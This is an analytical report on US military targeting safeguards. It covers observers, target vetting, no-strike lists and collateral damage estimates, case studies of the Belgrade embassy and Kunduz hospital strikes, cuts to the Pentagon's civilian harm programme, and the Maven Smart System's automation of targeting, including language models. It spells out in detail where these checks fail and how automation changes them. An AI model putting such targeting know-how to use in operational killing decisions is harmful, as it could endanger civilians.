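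The division generally required someone to confirm a target visually before the guns fired, but for counter-battery fire it accepted a radar detection instead. It sent 16 lawyers into the field. The senior lawyer, Colonel Lyle Cayce, reviewed 512 missions, and his commander never overruled his advice against an attack. But lawyers reviewing counter-battery fire did not know whether civilians were in the area at the time, and relied on pre-war population figures. Cayce tried to limit cluster strikes on populated areas to the night, "hoping kids were hunkered down".

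The weapon made this uncertainty more dangerous. At long range, the division's only rocket artillery scattered small explosives called submunitions. A standard volley of six rockets released 3,864 of them over a one-kilometre radius. If officers measured their 500-metre distance from the aiming point, a hospital could satisfy the rule and still be inside that area. The list also left out residential neighbourhoods. At the reported failure rate of 16%, about 600 submunitions from each volley would remain unexploded.

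US forces also fired submunitions along the routes of attack helicopters, at places where an Iraqi soldier with a shoulder-fired missile might be hiding, even if nobody had seen one. Like the harassment fire of 1966, this fire targeted possible enemy positions, but it had a more specific purpose.

Local elders in Nadir, a poor neighbourhood of al-Hilla, counted 38 civilians killed and 156 injured during and after an American cluster attack on March 31. Human Rights Watch (2003) estimated that cluster munitions, including those dropped from aircraft, killed or injured more than 1,000 civilians during the war. US Central Command replied that the military had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets and munitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*.

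British artillery had a stricter rule. Even for counter-battery fire, someone on the ground or watching drone video had to check the area for civilians first. Colonel Gil Baldwin told Human Rights Watch that his gunners never fired "where we couldn't see". Yet British cluster shells caused dozens of civilian casualties in and around Basra. In one neighbourhood, gunners aimed at Iraqi tanks in a date grove surrounded by houses, and the submunitions injured nine members of one family. Human Rights Watch concluded that observers had either ignored civilians or failed to see them.

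American cluster fire caused hundreds of casualties, but the Americans fired far more of these weapons than the British, so this does not prove that the British rule worked better. Human Rights Watch also does not establish how many of those casualties came from missions based on radar alone. It found that most, if not all, of the cluster strikes it examined were aimed at legitimate military targets. In those cases, an observer could have correctly confirmed the target and still approved a strike that killed people living around it.

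### Whether observers were ever a general safeguard

The first premise is false as a general statement. In 1966, American gunners in Vietnam routinely fired most of their shells without an observer. Bomber crews relied on radar operators who could not see the target. Even when an army insisted on an observer, as the British did at Basra, civilians were killed. Comparing today's software only with a careful forward air controller therefore makes past practice look better than it usually was.

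This history can also be read as evidence that human spotters were valuable. *Kill Chain* argues that the North Vietnamese could fool Igloo White because nobody in the process could look at what the sensors had detected. That is too sweeping for the whole campaign, which made heavy use of pilots' sightings, but it fits the strikes on predicted positions. General Collins also thought unobserved shelling was wasteful while it was still routine. The British demanded a second look at radar targets even though it took extra time, which suggests they thought it was useful.

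A spotter helps more with some errors than with others. Someone watching Neak Luong could have reported that bombs were falling on the wrong place, and someone with a clear view of a road could have told a truck from a recording of one. Families inside houses near a tank are much harder to see. Even if the observer knows they are there, a weapon that covers a whole neighbourhood will probably hit them. There is little basis for estimating how many civilians an observer would have saved from the Army's harassment fire, because often nobody went to see where the shells had landed.

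The effect of automation therefore depends on what it replaces. Where a battery fired at map positions that nobody watched, a computer that blocks fire near listed hospitals may protect civilians better. But replacing a controller who had to see the target removes a chance to notice a hospital that is missing from the list.

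## Target vetting, no-strike lists and damage estimates

For a deliberate target, the military relies on a file for much of what an observer provides in other attacks. Staff may choose a building months before anyone attacks it, and the officers who approve the strike may know it only from photographs, coordinates and written intelligence. The file goes through a series of checks before a crew receives the mission. Most of the US rules for these checks come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. The versions described below date from 2015 to 2018, so current rules may differ, and commands can adapt some of the steps.

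| Check | Kind | If the record is silent or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Veto | The old description stands until someone corrects it |
| Target file | Fail-safe for completeness | An incomplete file goes back, but a complete and wrong one advances |
| Vetting | Advice, weaker than a veto | The commander may go ahead without a vote |
| Validation | Fail-safe for authority | Without approval, the site is not a target |
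| Legal review | Advice to the approving officer | The lawyer relies on the facts in the file |
| No-strike list | Veto | The strike goes ahead |
| Damage estimate | Fail-safe for identification, veto for nearby civilians | The estimate stops without an identification, but leaves out civilians nobody knows about |
| Last review | Fail-safe for identification, veto for the no-strike list | A building that matches its photograph can pass with an old description |

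### The database entry and the target file

The process starts with an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds US intelligence on foreign military and civilian sites. Each entry includes coordinates and a five-digit category code for the site's function. Code 43410 means a hospital, and codes beginning with 496 cover civilian schools. An entry can stay in the database for years without anyone confirming it. The school in Minab was still classified as military in the database, according to *Kill Chain*.

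Analysts nominate sites they think are worth attacking and build an electronic file for each, with images, sources and explanations of what the site does for the enemy. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes this file as the evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent arms store and not an ordinary shop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules (2016) require an independent reviewer to check the file and return it if it falls short. This stops files with missing information, but a file that relies on old reports can still pass.

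Each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence supporting a target may be. When the intelligence passes that limit, staff take the target off the list, and it should go through vetting and validation again before they put it back. This check is fail-safe because a target comes off the list if no new intelligence arrives. Its value depends on how long the limit is and what counts as new intelligence. A new report that repeats an old description might keep a target on the list without anyone having looked at the target again.

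### Vetting and validation

Vetting tests whether the intelligence on a target is accurate. A command normally sends about 20 candidate targets at a time to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery. The agencies have ten working days to respond, or 48 hours in urgent cases. They examine nine elements of each target, including its location, function and sources, and vote to agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain.

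An agency abstains if it has no relevant expertise or no intelligence of its own, because its vote could be mistaken for independent confirmation. If an agency doesn't reply, the command must not record this as an abstention. Staff must write that they received no vote and tell the officer responsible for approving the target, who may still approve it.

In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting, but warned that this was "not recommended" and could significantly increase risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) called vetting optional and reserved it for targets that commanders thought analysts might have misunderstood, or that might also have a civilian use. They argued that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take time away from the riskiest ones.

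That is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts, but it requires someone to suspect a problem first. A school listed in the database as a barracks looks like any other barracks. Even if the vetters vote against a target, the commander isn't bound by their vote.

Validation is the check that an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. The commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides after hearing from a legal adviser. Until they approve it, the site is only a candidate target. Validation happens when staff put the target on a list for planning and again when they put it on the list for attack. The legal adviser can recommend restrictions or advise against the strike, but if a clinic is wrongly recorded in the file as an arms store, the advice will be based on that mistake.

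### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list for its area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains that staff can start one by searching the database for the category codes of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools, mosques, dams and refugee camps. They then add sites reported by other government departments, allies and outside organisations. They may add a site before verifying it, which protects it while they check.

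Because staff use the same database for both lists, one wrong code can put a building on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. Staff compare the two lists whenever either changes, but the comparison finds only sites that appear on both.

Coverage may also be thinner outside large cities. When a command has no target list or search area, the Joint Chiefs tell staff to start with the national and regional capitals, then cover other cities from largest to smallest, leaving towns with fewer than 20,000 people until last.

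A protected building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Normally, the regional commander or a designated representative must then remove it from the no-strike list before an attack. Troops don't have to wait for this if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent. For hospitals, the Geneva Conventions also require a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply.

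### How staff estimate the damage

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian buildings near the target. The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, and stops the estimate if nobody has. The analyst isn't responsible for making the identification, and may be confirming only that somebody else made one.

The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian sites inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst goes to the next of five levels:

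1. Level 1 uses one radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
2. Level 2 uses radii for precision-guided weapons.
3. Level 3 considers particular weapons and ways of using them, including unguided bombs and artillery.
4. Level 4 concentrates on damage to buildings and adds restrictions, such as making a bomb explode underground or inside the target.
5. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties from population tables and a factor for the type of weapon.

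The radius allows for errors in finding the target and hitting it. Suppose 90% of bombs land within six metres of the aiming point, and the measured position of the target is within eight metres of the true one 90% of the time. The method combines these errors as √(6² + 8²), which gives 10 metres. If the bomb's fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres, the analyst adds the 10 metres and extends the hazard area 160 metres from the edge of the target. If there is a school inside that area, say 140 metres away, the analyst moves to the next level.

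At the first three levels, the method allows a risk of serious wounds of just under 10% for someone standing unprotected in the open, even outside the line.

Under the 2015 rules, a strike also needed approval from the defense secretary or the president if its Level 5 estimate exceeded the operation's casualty limit. The Pentagon removed this limit from its doctrine in 2018, although commanders still had to refer some sensitive targets to higher authorities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that having such a limit forced officers to discuss what harm was acceptable. The Pentagon maintained that its estimates were already rigorous.

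The damage estimates leave out people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as someone driving past or walking down the street. They assume that weapons work properly, and they don't include secondary explosions from ammunition or fuel. For artillery, they also leave out the shells fired to adjust aim, although the first of these may land hundreds of metres from the target.

Staff should use imagery no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no change in nearby civilian sites, but it may show no change only because nobody has looked. If recent imagery is unavailable, the analyst must explain the added risk to the commander, who can accept it. The 90-day rule also doesn't require anyone to update the database, so a recent photograph can accompany a description that is years old.

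The estimate also cannot correct the misidentification of a target, which the Joint Chiefs name as the cause of most collateral damage incidents. The 10-metre error in the example covers only small mistakes in measuring the chosen building's position.

### The last review before an attack

Before an attack, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list, and someone must positively identify it again. For a planned target, the 2018 doctrine describes these final steps as confirming earlier decisions, and changing or cancelling them where necessary. Commanders should also give the intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns, especially if much time has passed since validation.

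How much this second identification adds depends on what people compare. A crew might match the building below to a photograph in the file, which could catch a wrong coordinate. But an arms store that has become a clinic may still match its photograph. To catch the change of use, someone has to look for signs of it, such as patients arriving.

For a dynamic target, a ground controller, forward observer or aircrew can make a quick damage estimate in the field, usually verbally. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that carries a higher risk. The people making the estimate may see the target, but they have less time to examine its surroundings and may not have the full no-strike list.

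### Why the checks must be independent

Several reviews protect civilians much better if each reviewer can catch mistakes the others miss. Suppose a command has 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and sends them through three reviewers who each catch 80% of errors. If they work independently, the first reviewer misses four wrong targets on average, the second misses 0.8 of those four, and the third misses 0.16. About one wrong target would get through for every six such lists.

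If the second and third reviewers accept the first one's conclusion, they catch nothing new, and four wrong targets get through review. If the errors are in files that all three trust, nobody has a reason to object, and all 20 wrong targets may get through, each with three approvals.

A list will probably contain both kinds of error. If five of the 20 errors come from the shared files and the three reviewers can catch the other 15 independently, about 5.12 will remain. A fourth reviewer reading the same files would still leave about 5.02. Someone with separate information who caught 80% of the errors left by the first three would leave about one. That person could be an observer watching the building or a local aid worker who knows what it is. An observer's main advantage over another reviewer is therefore being able to see the building.

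### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

During the bombing of Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one during the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. *Kill Chain*, drawing on Jon Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power*, recounts how CIA analysts, who had a street address but no coordinates, tried to work out the location from three outdated maps and mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the right building. American bombs hit the embassy on May 7 and killed three Chinese journalists.

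Several checks failed to catch the mistake that led to the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, told Congress that the CIA had no written procedures for choosing targets. The databases did not show that the location given for the procurement agency was wrong. They also still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so a no-strike check based on them would have protected its former building.

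Lindsay, who was a US Navy intelligence officer during the war, calls the problem circular reporting. Each review relied on the one before it, and the accumulating documents "created the illusion of multiple validations". The slide presenting the embassy looked as well checked as hundreds of others. This matches the case in the example where the error is in a file that every reviewer trusts.

One intelligence analyst did have doubts and telephoned headquarters on the night of the strike. When someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, he could not explain a concern, and the strike went ahead. The question did not address the analysts' mistake, which endangered people inside the target. His call, like the imagery analysts' doubts in Uruzgan, could act only as a veto.

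In June 1999, Pickering gave the Chinese government the American explanation for bombing its embassy (*State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999). China rejected the claim that the bombing was an accident. In July, Hamre promised Congress that the Pentagon would change its targeting procedures (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999).

The 2016 voting rules address part of the problem by requiring each agency to judge the location and say when it has no information of its own. But the State Department, which knew in 1999 that the embassy had moved, is not one of the four agencies that normally vote. A command may invite it to take part but doesn't need its vote.

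Lindsay saw similar pressure when he later studied special operations in Iraq. As staff collected more material on a target, they became less inclined to ask whether the person was really an enemy. They had more ways to add to a file than to test it. A thick file can therefore show how much work staff put into a target without showing that they checked whether the person was an enemy.

### The hospital in Kunduz

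On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, the Afghan city near the site of the 2009 tanker strike, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list at the right location, unlike the embassy in Belgrade. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military days earlier.

That November, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military's investigation. US Central Command released a fuller account in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to help troops in combat, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A communications failure then kept them from receiving information in flight.

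Afghan forces wanted support against a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. The gunship had moved away from its normal position after a missile threat, which made its targeting systems less accurate. When the crew entered the building's correct coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description relayed from Afghan troops and chose the hospital. After the aircraft moved closer, the same coordinates pointed to the intended building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The American ground commander, who authorized the attack, could see neither building.

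About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. Staff there could have stopped the attack, and their no-strike list had the hospital's correct location, but they did not notice the match in time. A computer comparing the coordinates with the list could have raised an alarm, as the US Army's artillery systems did in Iraq in 2003.

The attack lasted about half an hour. MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes after it began, but headquarters did not recognise the mistake until the gunship had stopped firing. Rules on formal damage estimates might not have helped either, because those the Joint Chiefs issued that December did not require an estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, the largest the gunship carried.

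The military disciplined 16 people. Central Command found that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. MSF called for an independent investigation.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

After years of investigations into civilian deaths, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. According to Just Security, the plan required teams at the combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, to study the civilian environment and assess harm. This could give planners information that target files lacked. Some staff also served as a "red team" that challenged proposed strikes. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train personnel and collect lessons from past operations.

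The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly carried out seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly carried out the other four. But fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee had not assigned responsibility for many tasks until December 2024. A shared system for managing data on civilian harm was due to start in October 2025.

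Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he offered three choices: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. US Central Command warned that losing staff would increase the risk of "target misidentification".

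The cuts went much further than the commanders wanted:

- The programme as a whole fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, by the start of the war with Iran in February 2026.
- Central Command went from 16 people to one, although it had said it needed at least nine.
- The Center of Excellence fell from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica gives a lower starting figure of roughly 30.

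Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that formally closing the centre would need approval from Congress. The Army instead absorbed it into other policy offices in June 2025, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Pentagon also ended funding for the data system, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The Intercept reported that the centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

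None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by its deadline at the end of September 2025. By April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision on the programme, but most of its staff and money were gone. The inspector general warned in May 2026 that the Pentagon might not be able to comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

The evidence that the cuts caused particular deaths is weaker. The 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's count, and most of the deaths came from two strikes. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that abandoning the reforms contributed to higher civilian casualties. That is plausible, since the programme had employed people to question targets and study where civilians were. But its staff could advise against a strike but not stop it, and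 nobody has published a comparison showing how many bad targets they caught before the cuts.

In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. His plan would let all the regional commands rebuild their teams and would move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders whom Hegseth had consulted supported it. The plan was still a proposal when Defense One described it that August.

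## How the Maven Smart System moves a target from detection to strike

US commands now use the Maven Smart System for much of their targeting work. The software puts sensor data on a map, highlights possible targets and moves each one through approval and assignment to a weapon. It has automated some of the jobs people used to do in this process, and people now do others on a screen. A related tool from the company that makes Maven searches for schools and hospitals near a target.

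### From drone video to a permanent programme

Project Maven began because the Pentagon had too few people to watch its drone video. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the research institute CSIS. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a team to apply AI to the problem and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Work had already seen a demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

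Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Palantir then built the map display that became the Maven Smart System. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026) that Cukor had fought to bypass the military's intelligence side and deliver AI straight to the people running operations.

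The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing the system in 2020. That summer, at a base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers agreed with the identification, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, whose crew destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* calls this the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

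After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find targets for the Ukrainians. It called these targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 of them on some days and 267 on the busiest.

Every US combatant command was using the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) put the deadline at the end of the fiscal year, in September. The Pentagon also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more of its staff access, DefenseScoop reported in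 August 2026.

### How the software finds a possible target

If an enemy missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse, Maven may receive a satellite image of it, a drone video, a radar return and an intercepted radio signal. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly.

Analysts used to gather this material from separate systems, some of which printed their results in different places. Cukor said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven has automated most of the collecting. Its sources probably include the military's own target databases, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. An outdated description of the warehouse could therefore appear on the new map beside this morning's satellite image.

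Computer-vision models, trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, then examine the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst, who used to examine the images first, now reviews the boxes the software has drawn.

Many images would never have been examined by a person anyway. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures. The software has added a check if nobody would otherwise have opened the image of the launcher. The change is less clearly an improvement if an analyst would have searched the whole scene, because someone checking a box on the image may pay less attention to the houses around it.

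*Kill Chain* notes that the models also give a confidence score. The score reflects how closely the object resembles examples in the model's training data. An analyst cannot tell from a high score for "launcher" whether people are living in the warehouse.

Staff can set a minimum score below which the software shows no box. A higher minimum reduces false alarms but hides more real targets. In a hypothetical area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, a model at a low setting might find 90 of the launchers and mislabel 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 99 of them. Because launchers are rare, even this 1% error rate makes more than half of the analyst's 189 boxes wrong. At a stricter setting, the model might find only 60 launchers but mislabel just ten other vehicles. Only one box in seven would then be wrong, but the analyst would not see 40 of the launchers.

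### How often the software has been right

When the Maven team took its first algorithms to Somalia in late 2017, the software processed each frame of video separately, so the boxes marking its detections flickered on and off, and the operators soon disconnected it. The team sent someone to work alongside the operators and improve the display, including deciding whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. More than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

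Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that, according to Manson's book, the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

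Those figures are now old. Developers worked with the corps to update the system in 90-day cycles. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024), describes soldiers asking the developers to fix an algorithm that had got worse when the weather changed. Soldiers also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The current models are probably much better, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published newer figures. Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards in his memo, according to Bloomberg (2026).

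A system could score perfectly at recognising tanks and still make the kind of mistakes that killed people in Belgrade and Kabul, which were about what a building was for and who was driving a car.

### From a detection to an order to fire

According to *Kill Chain*, three clicks turn the box around the launcher into a formal detection and put it into the targeting pipeline. The launcher then appears as a card on a board like those office workers use to manage projects. The board's columns represent stages of the process, and the card moves from left to right as staff complete each one.

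Staff used to move target data between eight or nine systems by hand. "Humans were literally moving detections left and right," the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026. Maven has removed most of those transfers. They gave everyone who handled a target a chance to question it, for example if a supposed barracks had a playground, though nobody designed them as a check. *Kill Chain* argues that this informal judgement was how organisations caught mistakes. Probasco considers the manual process inefficient and prone to its own errors, such as mistakes in copying data. There seems to be no count of how many bad targets people caught during these transfers, or how many mistakes they introduced.

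Several specialists also worked on a target before an attack. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes intelligence staff who built the lists of targets and protected sites, a "weaponeer" who matched targets with munitions, a lawyer who advised the commander, and planners who turned the result into orders.

Target approval now takes place in Maven, where a user sends a request and the chain of command approves it. The system can limit what each person sees according to their role. If the target's card cannot leave its column until an officer approves it, approval is still a fail-safe check on authority. But *Kill Chain* reports that, depending on the user, the system either sends the target to an officer for approval or moves it directly to execution. Whether a second person has to agree therefore depends on the user's authority and how the command has set up the software.

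An approval also records only that an officer agreed. The officer may have studied live video of the launcher or read a one-line description. The column does not change what the officer has to examine unless the command adds a stage that requires a fresh look.

The software has partly automated the weaponeer's job. It proposes aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer then chooses one. This speeds up the decision about how to attack but doesn't help anyone decide whether the launcher should be attacked.

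The user can then order the strike from the same screen. In the 2020 test, a digital message to the launcher crew replaced an observer's spoken call for fire. The software did not remove an observer from every attack, because the joint manual still requires a controller's clearance for air attacks close to friendly troops, and missile crews firing at coordinates far behind the front usually had no observer before Maven.

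After the strike, staff use drone or satellite feeds to watch the result, which used to be an artillery observer's job. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also go through damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the team building the system counted six points where a person took part in a decision that could lead to a strike. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to attack. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

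### What language models add

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary words, came to Maven years after the computer vision and the approval board. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks.

An analyst can ask a language model what has changed around the warehouse this week without opening each report. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible plans. Other tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build their own assistants, and look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

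Accounts differ on how close language models come to choosing targets. *Kill Chain* says that no language model detects targets, combines sensor data or matches weapons to targets. Defense One likewise calls Claude an add-on that does not directly recommend targets. But Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by importance.

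These accounts are consistent if other software finds the launcher in the satellite image and the language model works on the resulting records. The model could then help rank the launcher third on a list instead of three-hundredth, and so affect whether anyone attacks it that day. It could also summarise a ten-page file on a building in one paragraph and leave out the date of the oldest report. A person writing the summary could make the same omission, but might also have first-hand knowledge of the building, for example from having driven past it.

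Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Most of the steps from detection to strike would work the same way with another company's language model or without one.

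### The automated search for schools and hospitals

A collateral damage estimate depends on someone finding the civilian buildings near the target. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework automates this search. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the software takes the target's position, searches everything within a set distance, and reports any schools, hospitals, housing or other protected sites in the data. The analyst who used to compare lists and maps now reviews the results.

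The command using the tool decides how far to search, which data to search and how many times to repeat the search before a strike. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but everything else is optional.

A small radius can miss a school just outside it, and a large one can produce more results than staff have time to read. The area grows with the square of the radius, so if listed buildings are evenly spread, a target with 20 of them within 300 metres will have about 80 within 600 metres.

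Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date, and suggest adding phone locations, social media posts, and reports from journalists and aid groups. Target Workbench, a separate Palantir program, can use AI to find signs of civilians in this material, and an officer then accepts or rejects each sign.

These sources can add information to the search that another review of the same file cannot. If the database lists a building as a barracks, and an aid group's map shows a school at the same spot, a search that includes the map will return a school at a distance of zero. A search of the no-strike list alone will miss the school if staff built that list from the same database.

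The tool cannot find people or buildings that are missing from its data. A clinic that opened last month may not be on any map, families sheltering in an empty factory may have switched off their phones, and children can walk into the area after the search has finished. A command can make the search compulsory, but it is still a veto check, and an empty result may mean only that nobody has recorded the civilians who are there.

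The tool is suited to the kind of error made in the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, when staff had the hospital on their no-strike list but did not notice that it matched the target. Someone would still have had to see the tool's warning and contact the aircraft's crew.

The magazine saw the tools at a 2025 trade demonstration, which is weak evidence of how commands set them up in a war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who ran the early air campaign in Afghanistan, welcomed the tools but doubted they would matter in a war with China. He expected such a war to involve thousands of targets a day, with senior commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war, and that anything that could reduce the harm was worth considering.

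### How many targets the system can handle

Probasco's most quoted finding is that, in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An officer told C4ISRNET in August 2024 that the corps could pass on a target in under a minute.

The exercises are good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence for CSIS's view that it does so without any loss of rigour or judgement, because the corps' commander measured progress by efficiency in handling targets. The 2003 operation also did not set a high standard for accuracy. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and *Kill Chain* reports that none killed the intended person.

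Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which leaves people very little time for each one. The goal doesn't mean 1,000 strikes an hour, because the decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them.

An official told Manson that US forces could strike fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, by his or her estimate. Computer vision and the new workflow raised that to 1,000, and language models to as many as 5,000, according to AIChief, a website that summarises the figures. CSIS says the claim of a fivefold gain from language models came from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the programme. The figures are estimates of capacity from someone with an interest in the result.

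In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and Central Command's planners used Maven to help. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Manson pointed out that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Staff can prepare deliberate targets months ahead, so an opening day's total depends heavily on how many files are ready and how many aircraft and missiles are available. The average afterwards was about a third of the capacity the official had claimed even before language models. This suggests that something other than the software, perhaps the supply of weapons or worthwhile targets, limited the pace for most of the campaign.

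### Somalia before and after Maven

The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians looked at Somalia, where US forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compared the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
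|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The strike and casualty counts come from Airwars' records, as reported in Bot Mutiny. The number of strikes rose by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of civilian deaths by a factor of about 3.2. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

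Maven could have contributed to both parts of the increase, since software that finds targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. But the Trump administration had also relaxed the rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 the administration designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

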